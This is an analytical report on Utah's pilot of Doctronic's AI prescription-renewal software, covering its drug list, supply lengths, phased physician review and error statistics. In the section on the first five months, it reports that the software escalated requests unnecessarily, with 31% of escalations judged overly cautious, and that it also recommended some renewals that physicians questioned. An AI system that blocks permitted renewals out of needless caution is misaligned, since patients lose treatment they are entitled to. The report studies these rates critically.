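The injectable exclusion is harder to confirm because Schedule C rarely gives a drug's form. Schedule C lists medroxyprogesterone for contraception, which seems to contradict the exclusion because the contraceptive form is an injection given about every three months. The tablets treat other conditions, such as missed periods. Doctronic may intend to renew only the tablets, in which case the listed diagnosis is wrong. A column for the drug's form would show which one is meant.

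### Drugs that need laboratory tests

The laboratory exclusion keeps out some of the drugs that need the closest monitoring. Besides warfarin and methotrexate, Schedule C omits lithium, for bipolar disorder, and digoxin, for heart disease. Patients on lithium need regular tests because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. But many drugs that remain on the list also need tests.

US labeling recommends that adults on a stable dose of levothyroxine have a test every 6 to 12 months for TSH, a hormone that shows whether the thyroid dose is too high or too low. For metformin, it recommends a kidney test at least once a year, and more often for patients at higher risk, such as the elderly. A patient whose estimated kidney filtration rate has fallen below 30 must stop taking metformin, because the drug can contribute to a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. Most people who take either drug take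 it for years, so these tests are routine in the ordinary sense.

Spironolactone, which treats heart failure and high blood pressure, can raise potassium enough to stop the heart. Furosemide, which removes excess fluid, can lower potassium and dehydrate the patient. Of the 42 cardiovascular entries, 19 contain a diuretic or a drug of the same type as lisinopril or losartan. Doctors usually check kidney function and potassium levels in patients who take any of these drugs.

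Hydroxychloroquine, used for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, is not covered by the exclusion because its most important test is done in an eye clinic, not a laboratory. The drug can permanently damage the retina. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends an examination within the first year and yearly screening after five years, or sooner for patients at high risk. Screening can find the damage before the patient notices it. By the time a patient reports a change in sight to a chatbot, it may be too late to prevent the loss.

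The list would largely comply if the office meant to exclude only drugs whose dose depends on frequent blood tests, such as warfarin. But the office's argument against requiring full health records depends on a broader exclusion, which the list doesn't meet because it includes metformin and levothyroxine.

Excluding every drug that needs an annual test would eliminate much of the list and turn away many of the patients the pilot is meant to help. It would be better for Schedule C to give the required test for each drug, the maximum age of the result and the range it must fall within for the software to renew. For levothyroxine, this might be a normal TSH result from the past 12 months. A patient without one would go to a physician.

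### Cough capsules and migraine tablets

In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot was limited to drugs for "specific chronic conditions". However, Schedule C includes benzonatate, which doctors usually prescribe for a cough that should pass within weeks.

A patient who asks for benzonatate again three months later may still have the same cough. That cough needs an explanation, which could be asthma or a side effect of lisinopril. If the patient has caught a new cold, the request is for a new complaint and should count as initiation. The patient may also just want capsules to keep at home. At the usual three capsules a day, a 30-day supply, the smallest the software may authorize, is 90 capsules, and an overdose can kill a young child within an hour. None of these reasons justifies having software issue another month's supply.

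Phenazopyridine, which relieves the pain of a urinary infection, is even less suited to renewal. US labeling limits it to two days when the patient is also taking an antibiotic. A patient who still has pain after that may need a different antibiotic, and another month of pain relief could hide a worsening infection. Ketorolac, which has a five-day limit, raises the same problem.

US labeling advises against taking metoclopramide, a drug for nausea and slow emptying of the stomach, for more than 12 weeks in most cases, although it can look like a long-term drug. Longer use raises the risk of tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that may be permanent. Twelve weeks is 84 days, so a single 90-day renewal exceeds the limit even without counting the time the patient has already taken the drug.

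Other drugs for occasional use belong on the list. A patient with migraine may need rizatriptan for many years, and one with angina may need nitroglycerin within reach at all times. The software should ask how often the patient uses the drug. If a patient used to take rizatriptan twice a month and now takes it 12 times a month, the drug may be causing some of the headaches. More frequent use of nitroglycerin may mean that a heart attack is near, and that patient needs urgent care as well as more tablets.

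Doctronic could handle most of this by removing drugs that have no plausible 30-day use and setting a maximum quantity for those that patients take only as needed, but Schedule C does neither.

### Why flecainide and butalbital came off

The office's FAQ confirms that Doctronic's list has lost two drugs, flecainide and butalbital.

Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them, particularly in a damaged heart. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1991, researchers gave flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo to people who had survived a heart attack. Of the 755 patients on either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A patient might therefore take flecainide safely for years, have a heart attack, and then be in danger from the same dose. A pharmacy record wouldn't show the heart attack, although newly prescribed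 heart drugs might be a sign of it.

According to the May memorandum, several Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and Doctronic removed the additional drugs they identified as riskier. Flecainide stayed on the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about drugs that remained, and the office then proposed removing flecainide and, "on the same reasoning", other drugs for irregular heart rhythms. Flecainide was the only drug in Schedule C with arrhythmia as its diagnosis, but metoprolol, diltiazem and verapamil can also treat irregular rhythms. The FAQ doesn't mention removing those three.

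The memorandum doesn't discuss butalbital, and the FAQ gives no reason for its removal. Schedule C had listed it in a headache tablet with acetaminophen and caffeine. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. Federal law controls it, but the government has long exempted this combination from most of the restrictions. The tablet could therefore pass a legal screen that excludes controlled substances, despite carrying much of the risk the screen is meant to exclude. Frequent use can also make headaches worse, so a patient who keeps asking for more may need a different treatment.

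Removing two of 192 entries leaves 190, the number on Doctronic's page. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the partnership, gives 191. These totals don't help establish when the entries were removed, because Becker's Hospital Review had already reported 190 in January, months before the office proposed dropping flecainide.

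### The safeguards proposed in May

For other drugs that worried board members, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed keeping them on the list under stricter conditions.

| Drug | Limits on renewal | Tests | Physician visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Screening before every renewal, and a first supply of 30 days | Current laboratory results on file before release | At about day 90, to reassess kidney function and the need for the drug, then twice a year |
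| Short steroid tapers, such as methylprednisolone or prednisone | No renewal by the software alone, and an active prescription for each course | None specified | None specified |
| Long-term prednisone | Renewal depends on the visits | Documented evaluation of blood sugar, bone density and adrenal suppression | At day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | None beyond the test and visit | Basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first renewal | At day 90, to reassess electrolytes and blood pressure |

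A basic metabolic panel is a common blood test that covers kidney function, blood sugar, and electrolytes such as sodium and potassium.

For the three drugs that prevent clots, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood and prolonged bleeding from small injuries. It would also have to ask about symptoms of bleeding in the brain, any recent or planned invasive procedure, and whether the patient had recently started aspirin or an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. If the patient answered yes to any of these questions, the request would go to a physician.

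These are sensible questions, but the one about painkillers can miss long-term use. A patient who has taken ibuprofen every day for years could truthfully say they hadn't started it recently. The general interview asks about other medicines, but the patient may not mention ibuprofen there either.

The proposals are also inconsistent. Clopidogrel would need laboratory results and regular visits, but ticagrelor would need neither, even though it prevents clots in much the same way and carries a boxed warning about bleeding. Chlorthalidone would need a blood test, while hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic that appears in four entries, would not. Furosemide and spironolactone would have no new conditions either. The office seems to have answered the boards' complaints drug by drug without checking the rest of the list for drugs with the same risks.

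The steroid proposal is broader, because the office gives methylprednisolone and prednisone only as examples. It should also cover a short course of dexamethasone. But the schedule of visits lists only prednisone, so it might not cover a patient on long-term prednisolone, which the body makes from prednisone.

The state has clearly confirmed only one of these drug-specific proposals, the removal of flecainide. The FAQ's answer about changes to the contract doesn't mention the screening questions, tests or visits. The State of Utah's slides mention a clarified process for "certain drugs," which may refer to some or all of these safeguards.

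The office may have kept the safeguards even though the FAQ doesn't mention them. It had asked Doctronic to document that they were in place. Section 6 of the agreement also requires the company to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, so the office could have imposed them by letter without changing the contract. But patients on apixaban and their doctors still can't tell from the published terms whether the software needs a recent kidney test before renewing the drug.

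### The lists for Legion and August AI

The three renewal pilots have separate lists that range from roughly 20 to roughly 200 drugs, according to the FAQ. Doctronic's is at the upper end. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's list as limited to maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. Legion's list excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Xanax) and antipsychotics. The antipsychotic exclusion has more effect than the benzodiazepine one, because benzodiazepines are already controlled substances, while antipsychotics aren't and would otherwise be eligible. Doctronic's list has no antipsychotics either, but its agreement doesn't mention them as a category.

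Both lists include antidepressants (Doctronic's has 11), but the rules for renewing them differ. Legion's software must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement uses general triggers, such as a possible complication of the drug. Legion also requires a treatment plan from a psychiatrist, so someone who gets sertraline from a family doctor could use Doctronic but not Legion. That patient may have had less specialist attention, yet the published rules for their renewal are looser. Doctronic should adopt Legion's triggers for the antidepressants on its own list.

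For August AI, the FAQ gives only the limits that apply to all three companies. The list can't include controlled substances, and it covers common drugs for chronic conditions or mental health. The FAQ refers readers to the company's signed agreement for the specific drugs. Separate lists make sense for a psychiatry clinic and a general service, but the same drug shouldn't have weaker safeguards because a different company renews it.

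### How to judge a drug

Utah is approving more systems, so it would benefit from one set of criteria for all of them. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The office says in its FAQ that it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. This general principle is a good start, but it doesn't account for the harm of withholding a drug.

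Five questions would cover most of what matters in deciding which drugs the system may renew: how far the usual dose is from a harmful one, what tests the patient needs, how bad it is to continue the drug wrongly, how bad it is to stop it, and whether the patient would notice a problem in time.

| Criterion | Atorvastatin | Apixaban | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Wide, with usual doses from 10 to 80 mg a day | Narrower, with a lower dose for some frail patients | Fairly wide, with usual doses from 50 to 200 mg a day |
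| Tests | Cholesterol periodically, liver enzymes if there is reason for concern | Kidney function and blood count periodically | None for most patients, sodium for some older ones |
| Harm from continuing wrongly | Usually mild, rarely severe muscle damage | Possibly fatal bleeding | Mania, or depression that remains poorly treated |
| Harm from stopping | Builds up over months and years | Possible stroke within days or weeks | Withdrawal within days, possible relapse later |
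| How trouble shows | Usually as muscle pain or weakness | Sometimes not before a serious bleed | Often over days or weeks, though a manic patient may feel well |

Atorvastatin, a statin, is a good candidate for renewal by software. The patient can usually report muscle trouble, and the software can check for interacting drugs. If a cholesterol test is missing, the dose may be too low to protect the patient, but renewing the drug for another 90 days is rarely dangerous.

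Sertraline is also suitable if the software has firm rules for escalation. Few patients need a blood test, and running out can make them ill within days, so quick renewal is valuable. But the software relies on patients to describe their mood accurately. Someone who is becoming manic may report feeling better than ever, which could look like successful treatment in an interview about side effects. The software should ask about sleep, spending and unusual energy, and send any worrying answer to a physician at once.

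Apixaban should stay on the list only with something like the safeguards proposed in May. Even those would miss when a patient becomes old enough to need a lower dose. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the standard dose is 5 mg twice a day. US labeling halves it for a patient who meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. A woman who weighs 58 kg and has healthy kidneys should take 5 mg twice a day at 79 and 2.5 mg twice a day from her 80th birthday. Her symptoms, bottle and refill history could look the same before and after that birthday. If the software then renewed the 5 mg dose, it would comply with the ban on dose changes but give her twice the recommended amount.

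Doctronic already has her age from the identity check, so it would need only her weight and a recent creatinine result. The software couldn't order the lower dose, but it could send her to a physician before her tablets ran out. If Utah can't confirm that Doctronic checks age, weight and creatinine and has current test results, a physician should continue to approve every apixaban renewal, even if the software handles statins well.

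## Why 30, 60 or 90 days

Suppose Doctronic's software renews a woman's apixaban for 90 days on the day before she turns 80. From her birthday, her age and low weight together halve the recommended dose. She could take twice that dose for 89 days before the software interviews her again, compared with 29 days on a 30-day supply. A shorter supply means an earlier interview, but doesn't make the interview more likely to detect the problem. She would also need renewals more often, and each renewal is another chance to run out of a drug that prevents strokes.

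### Where the three lengths come from

The agreement doesn't explain the choice of 30, 60 and 90 days, but US pharmacies commonly dispense long-term drugs in these quantities. Many insurance plans cover 30 days at a time from a local pharmacy. They have long covered 90 days by mail, and many now cover 90 days at local pharmacies too.

Prescriptions are written for 30, 60 or 90 days mostly for financial reasons. Pharmacies usually charge the insurer a fee for each fill, and the patient often owes a copayment, so one 90-day fill can be cheaper to handle than three 30-day fills. But an insurer that pays for 90 days loses more if the patient stops the drug or changes plans after a week. Insurers watch quantities closely. The Utah Board of Pharmacy's May 2025 newsletter suggests that pharmacists cite the state's 100-day rule for combined refills if an insurance auditor questions a larger supply.

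Insurers might pay more readily for the usual quantities, which gives Doctronic a practical reason to use them. Its software sends the pharmacy a standard electronic prescription, which the patient's insurance may cover, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). A 45-day order might fit better with a patient's next blood test but be harder to get covered. None of these reasons depends on how quickly a patient's kidneys might deteriorate.

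The three lengths don't suit every drug on Doctronic's list. Birth control pills usually come in 28-day packs, so three packs last 84 days. Read literally, the rule doesn't allow an 84-day supply, although there is no obvious reason to object to one.

### How long a patient can go without a visit

The rule limits how much of a drug the AI can prescribe in one decision. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports a limit of one refill per request, so patients would have to return for every supply. Doctronic says it checks their identity and location each time.

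A human prescriber can authorize refills for much longer than 90 days at a time. Utah pharmacists could previously dispense refills of non-controlled drugs for up to one year after the prescription was issued. According to Sheard and Harvey's *Updates to Prescription Refills in Utah* (2026), a new law, HB 264, extends this to two years for prescriptions written on or after 6 May 2026. A Utah doctor can now authorize two years of lisinopril in one decision, whereas Doctronic's software would have to make at least eight. The doctor can also set an earlier expiry date. In Sheard and Harvey's example, a prescriber orders a 30-day supply with 12 refills but has them expire after 12 months, so the patient comes back for an evaluation.

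HB 264 could reduce demand for Doctronic's service, because fewer prescriptions will expire if doctors use the extra year. That effect shouldn't appear before May 2027, when the first prescriptions covered by the new law would have expired under the old one. Longer prescriptions would remove some of the same paperwork as Doctronic's service, without AI. Doctronic's application to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an American Medical Association article whose headline says that annual prescription refills can save physicians two hours a day.

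The time a patient can keep renewing without a visit is the days' supply multiplied by the number of renewals allowed, so the 90-day maximum doesn't limit it on its own.

The Doctronic agreement doesn't give that number. The FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises a limit for patients of all three companies but doesn't give the number either. The April letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to the medical board also omits it, requiring evaluation by a physician "at regular intervals".

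If Doctronic allowed four renewals of lisinopril, a patient who received 30 days at a time would need a visit after 120 days, while one who received 90 could wait 360. A limit in days would treat both patients alike. It also isn't clear whether a visit to a nurse practitioner would be enough. The letter refers to a physician, the contract to a clinician "licensed to practice medicine" in Utah, and the FAQ to a clinician licensed there.

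The contract also limits renewals without considering when the patient last saw a clinician. Suppose a doctor saw a patient in June 2026 and wrote a two-year prescription. If Doctronic's program were still running when the prescription expired, and the software issued four 90-day renewals, the patient could go almost three years without seeing a clinician.

For now, the pilot's short length limits how many renewals a patient can get. The state announced the service on 6 January 2026, and the agreement runs until late October. A patient who began on the day of the announcement could have obtained a fourth 90-day renewal in early October, enough to last until about New Year, unless an unpublished limit prevented it. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it may grant two. If Utah extends the pilot, it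 will need to set a numerical limit on renewals.

Patients need that figure too. Doctronic's page for patients, updated in July, advertises renewals with "no doctor's appointment required" and doesn't mention a limit. Someone who relied on it might not learn that they need a visit until they have only a few tablets left.

### Whether longer supplies improve adherence

Researchers have compared 30-day and 90-day supplies, mostly using pharmacy records. In *Medication Days' Supply, Adherence, Wastage, and Cost Among Chronic Patients in Medicaid* (2012), Taitel, Fensterheim, Kirkham and colleagues studied about 53,000 patients in California's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes. The patients took statins, blood-pressure drugs, SSRIs or diabetes tablets. Those who received 90 days' supply at a time had 20% higher adherence than those who received 30 days' supply, and tended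 to stay on treatment longer.

The researchers also measured waste, which they counted when a patient switched to another drug or strength before finishing a supply. Waste was similar in the two groups, and the researchers estimated that 90-day supplies still saved money after subtracting its cost. Several of the researchers worked for Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that supplied the data.

*Impact of Issuing Longer- Versus Shorter-Duration Prescriptions* (2018), a systematic review by King, Miani, Exley and colleagues, found nine studies that linked longer prescriptions with better adherence. The reviewers rated that evidence as moderate in quality. Six studies suggested that longer prescriptions might waste more medicine, but the reviewers rated that evidence as very low in quality. They found no eligible study that measured whether patients' health improved.

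Selection probably explains part of the difference in adherence. Doctors are more willing to prescribe 90 days to a patient who is doing well on a drug, and patients are more willing to accept 90 days if they intend to keep taking it. Someone who has just started, and may soon quit because of side effects, is more likely to get 30 days. The 90-day group would therefore look better even if the length of the supply had no effect. The healthy-adherer effect causes the same problem in studies of deaths.

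Pharmacy records can also exaggerate the benefit of longer supplies, because they show how much of a drug patients collect, not how much they take. Suppose two patients both quit after ten days and never return to the pharmacy. Over six months, the one who collected 30 tablets appears to have been covered for 17% of the time, and the one who collected 90 appears to have been covered for 50%.

A policy change can provide better evidence, because patients don't choose which supply they get. In 2001, North Carolina's Medicaid program cut the maximum supply from 100 days to 34. *Increasing Time Costs and Copayments for Prescription Drugs* (Domino et al., 2011) compared patients there with Medicaid patients in Georgia and found that adherence fell after the change. But North Carolina also raised the copayment for brand-name drugs, so the shorter supply may not explain the whole decline.

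Longer supplies therefore probably help, but by less than the 20% in the California study. None of these studies shows exactly how much of that difference is due to selection. They also mostly compare trips to the pharmacy under prescriptions that a clinician has already authorized. A Doctronic patient has to repeat the identity check and the interview for every supply, so a 30-day limit could burden them more than it did the patients in these studies.

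### Delays and lapses

Shorter supplies allow problems to be caught sooner but give patients more chances to run out. The figures below are illustrative estimates of both effects, based on simple assumptions and not on data from the pilot.

Suppose a new reason to stop a drug arises at a random moment between two renewals, and only the software's checks can detect it. If renewals are T days apart, the first check comes T/2 days later on average, and each further check comes T days after the last. If each check catches the problem with probability s, it takes an average of 1/s checks to catch it. The expected delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/s − 1), or T(1/s − 1/2).

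Suppose each renewal carries a 3% chance of a lapse, meaning the patient runs out of the drug. The chance of getting through 12 renewals without a lapse is 0.97^12, or about 69%, which leaves about a 31% chance of at least one. The table uses a 360-day year and assumes each check catches 80% of problems.

| Supply | Renewals a year | Expected delay in catching a problem | Yearly chance of at least one lapse |
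|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 22.5 days | 31% |
| 60 days | 6 | 45 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 4 | 67.5 days | 11% |

Shortening the supply from 90 days to 30 cuts the expected delay by 45 days but adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of a lapse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often problems arise and how long lapses last. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients develop a hidden reason to stop each year, and that each lapse lasts five days. The shorter supply would then spare those 100 patients a total of 225 days on a drug they should have stopped. It would also cause 24 more lapses, or 120 more days without a drug they needed. On these numbers, the 90-day supply is better only if a missed day does more than about twice the harm of a day of unsuitable treatment.

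The quality of the check matters as much as its timing. A check every 90 days that catches 80% of problems finds them as quickly, on average, as a check every 30 days that catches 36%. If patients grew tired of answering the same questions every month and clicked through them, the 30-day supply could lose its whole advantage.

Problems also tend to follow particular events rather than arise at random. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh points out that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after sudden, extraordinary events. A patient who leaves the hospital on day 5 of a 30-day supply needs someone to review their drugs that week, and no fixed interval ensures this. But patients, pharmacists and doctors will notice some problems before the next renewal, so the real delays could be shorter than those in the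 table.

The 3% chance of a lapse probably also varies between patients. A few disorganized patients may run out repeatedly, in which case fewer than 31% of patients would have a lapse, but some of them would have several. The chance also depends on when patients ask for more. David Nau, a pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that many patients won't know they have run out of refills until the pharmacy tells them. If Doctronic reminded patients ten days before their tablets ran out, it could make 30-day supplies safer without giving up the earlier check.

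### Why a visit does more than a shorter supply

The calculation's most important assumption is that the checks are independent, so that a problem missed in March still has an 80% chance of being caught in April. This is often false for software that asks the same questions and uses the same pharmacy database every time. If it doesn't ask the woman on apixaban for her weight, it will miss the need for a lower dose at every renewal, whether she renews 12 times a year under a 30-day limit or four times under a 90-day limit.

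Suppose instead that the software always catches 80% of problems at the next renewal and never catches the other 20%. A shorter supply doesn't help patients whose problems the software never catches, and they could stay on the wrong treatment indefinitely. They need a different kind of check, such as a visit to a clinician who can examine them, order tests and change the dose. The next table assumes that a visit catches everything the software missed.

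| Supply | Average delay with a visit every 360 days | Average delay with a visit every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48 days | 30 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 42 days |
| 90 days | 72 days | 54 days |

For example, with 90-day supplies and yearly visits, 80% of problems wait an average of 45 days for the next renewal, and 20% wait an average of 180 days for the next visit. The overall average is 72 days.

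With 90-day renewals and a visit every six months, the delay is 54 days, nearly as short as the 48 days with 30-day renewals and a yearly visit. The 90-day schedule requires four renewals a year instead of 12, but one more visit. The longest possible delay also falls from 360 days to 180, no matter what the software keeps missing. The AI office's proposed safeguards for apixaban combine a short first supply with physician visits.

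However, a visit helps only if the clinician checks for what the software couldn't detect. The contract allows telehealth, and a clinician on a video call can't take the patient's blood pressure or weigh them. A clinician who only repeats the software's questions may miss the same problems. Utah should specify what the visit has to include for each drug, such as a blood-pressure reading and a kidney test for lisinopril.

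A visit requirement can also cause a lapse if the patient can't get an appointment before the tablets run out. It would be better to set the maximum time since the last visit in days and warn patients one renewal in advance. If a patient reaches the limit with an appointment already booked, a physician could authorize a short final supply, provided the drug is safe enough to continue until the visit.

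## Physician review of the renewals and what it has found

Physician review of each renewal is a weaker check than a clinic visit, which can uncover problems that the software's questions miss, because the reviewer relies on the information the software collected. Review has still been the pilot's main safeguard. The agreement lets Doctronic reduce it in stages, so the results so far matter mainly as evidence of whether the software would be safe with less review.

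### The three phases

Schedule B of the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Approval rate, concordance, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
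| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time from request to transmission |

In the first two phases, physicians assess the software's decision as well as the medication history it takes, its screening for drug interactions and its reasoning about symptoms. Checking these steps could expose a fault before it causes harm, such as a failure to ask about ibuprofen when the patient happens not to take any. However, the reported results cover only the decisions.

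In phase two, a physician who objects to a renewal has to contact the pharmacy or the patient, who may already be taking the drug. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board in April that this review would come "soon after" the prescription, but Schedule B sets no deadline. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians at the same stage of Nolla Health's acne pilot review prescriptions weekly. Doctronic's deadline should be at least that strict, because a mistake with apixaban is far more urgent than one with an acne cream.

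According to Fierce Healthcare, however, the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. If the next 1,000 patients each renewed one drug, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The article may give the third phase's figure by mistake, although an unpublished change to the terms could also explain the difference.

Phase three includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of clinical outcomes. Before phase three, no benchmark measures what happens to patients after a renewal. Doctronic must report harm from a renewal only if the company becomes aware of it.

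Schedule B of the published agreement also names Doctronic's benchmarks without giving pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. The office has to approve Doctronic's move to phase two, but an outsider can't tell whether 91% concordance would be enough. If the office sets the number only after seeing the results, it may be tempted to accept whatever rate the software achieved.

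### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The original threshold of 250 patients covered all drugs together. If nearly all of those patients had taken statins or lisinopril, these fairly easy cases could have led to lighter review of apixaban. The office has since replaced that threshold with a separate count of 250 filled prescriptions for each medication group.

The FAQ describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, whereas Schedule B counts patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. Becker's Hospital Review reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions per medication class in January, before the office listed it as a change to the contract. Doctronic may have planned to apply the threshold by class before its contract required it.

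The new rule keeps rarely requested drugs under full review the longest. If the five drugs that prevent clots made up 3% of renewals, the pilot would need more than 8,300 renewals overall before that group reached 250. The longer review is sensible for these drugs because they can cause fatal bleeding.

But the FAQ doesn't specify whether phase two also works by group. If its 1,000 patients still come from the whole pilot, people renewing statins and allergy pills could fill all the places. The drugs that prevent clots could then go from full review straight to a monthly sample. Utah could avoid this by counting both phases separately for each group.

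### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Neither article gives the number of requests, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The office should have the number, because Doctronic must report each month how many requests the software accepted and denied. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise the percentages are. If physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals and agreed with 91, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. If they agreed with 910 out of 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

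The table applies the percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests to make them easier to interpret. It assumes that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the drug.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
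| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The software and the physician agree in 848 of these cases, or about 85%, compared with 91% for recommended renewals alone. Most of the disagreements are unnecessary escalations, which are usually the safer mistake.

The 65 cases in the top row matter more for safety. In these cases, the software recommended renewal but physicians saw a reason to pause. They make up a quarter of the 258 cases in which physicians saw such a reason. The recommendations weren't necessarily errors, since a missing laboratory result, for example, may turn out to be normal. But in phase two, the software would have sent all 65 renewals to the pharmacy before a physician looked at them.

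In its data sheet, the office welcomed the overcaution and wrote that it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The software currently can't distinguish the 87 unnecessary escalations from the 193 justified ones. Unless that improves, approving more of the 87 will also mean approving some of the 193.

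### The second physician

When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. In the imaginary 1,000 requests, the second physician would have agreed with the recommendation in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases, and both physicians would have wanted more information in the other 22 or so.

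This method can only raise the software's score. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected. A second physician might also have objected to some of the 655 cases that the first had approved, so the share of all renewals that both would have approved is at most 91%, and probably lower.

The second reviews show that some of the first physicians' objections were matters of judgment. One doctor may want a kidney test from the past six months before renewing lisinopril, while another accepts one from the past year. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah claims more broadly that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, but it gives no figures. A fair comparison would need two physicians to separately judge the same random set of requests, including requests that nobody disputed.

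Even then, a high rate of agreement could mean little. Two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). Researchers usually correct for this by reporting how far agreement exceeds the rate expected by chance.

### How serious the disagreements were

Doctronic also analyzed the disagreements for risk, using a previously published rating framework, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot's progress. All the reported cases were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The office wrote this about three months after launch, when it had received two monthly reports. The later slides describe the risk as "generally mild".

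These ratings are reassuring about the cases physicians caught, but the office hasn't named the framework on that page or given the number of cases in each category. The company rated only disagreements, so the ratings leave out any error that both the software and the physician missed.

At that time, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because some of the first patients would still have been finishing a 90-day supply, and harm from a neglected kidney problem could take longer to appear. A patient who went to hospital with a bleed might not mention Doctronic, and the hospital might have no reason to contact the company. Asking every patient about hospital visits and changes in treatment when their supply ran out would give Utah much better evidence than waiting for complaints.

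Outside testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The office replied that the pilot's guardrails greatly limit the chance of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits either. It had prioritized core safety figures and planned to collect data on economic and public-health outcomes later, including results for different groups of patients.

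### What concordance leaves out

A program can have a high concordance rate with physicians and still be useless as a safety check. If physicians would approve 95% of all renewal requests, a program that automatically approved every request would match their decisions 95% of the time, yet it would miss every patient who needed a physician.

In the table of 1,000 requests, Doctronic's software matches the physicians in 848 cases, while a program that approved everything would match them in 742. This is evidence that the software's escalations aren't random. But Utah should mainly watch how often the software escalates a request when a physician would have wanted it to, which is about 75% of the time on these figures.

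Even that number is meaningful only if the physicians are a reliable standard. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and under Schedule B they review decisions the software has already made. A doctor who has approved the last 20 recommendations may read the next one less carefully. Doctronic could test for this by having some physicians decide before they see the recommendation. It could also slip invented cases with known errors into the queue. If physicians caught 40 of 50, Utah would know that they miss about one serious error in five.

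In its letter to the medical board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected that concordance alone doesn't show the tool is safe for independent use. The objection is correct, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't resolve it, because the reviewers would still lack the same records.

Utah has begun a third-party evaluation and added outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. The validators can confirm that the company counted correctly, but they can't show that its physicians made the right decisions unless they also examine the cases. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews in the Nolla pilot. Utah could require the same for Doctronic, which would at least remove the company's control over who evaluates its software.

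### How much 250 clean renewals would prove

Even if the physicians find no serious error in a medication group's 250 renewals, the true error rate could be well above zero. When each renewal has a chance p of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. So at 95% confidence, 250 clean renewals rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, or one in 84. At that rate, software issuing 1,000 renewals a month would make about 12 serious errors a month.

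| Renewals with no serious error found | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These are upper limits, and the software's true error rate could be far lower. But the limit Utah should insist on depends on the drug. A 1% error rate might be tolerable if the usual error is a late cholesterol test, but unacceptable if it is an untreated bleed.

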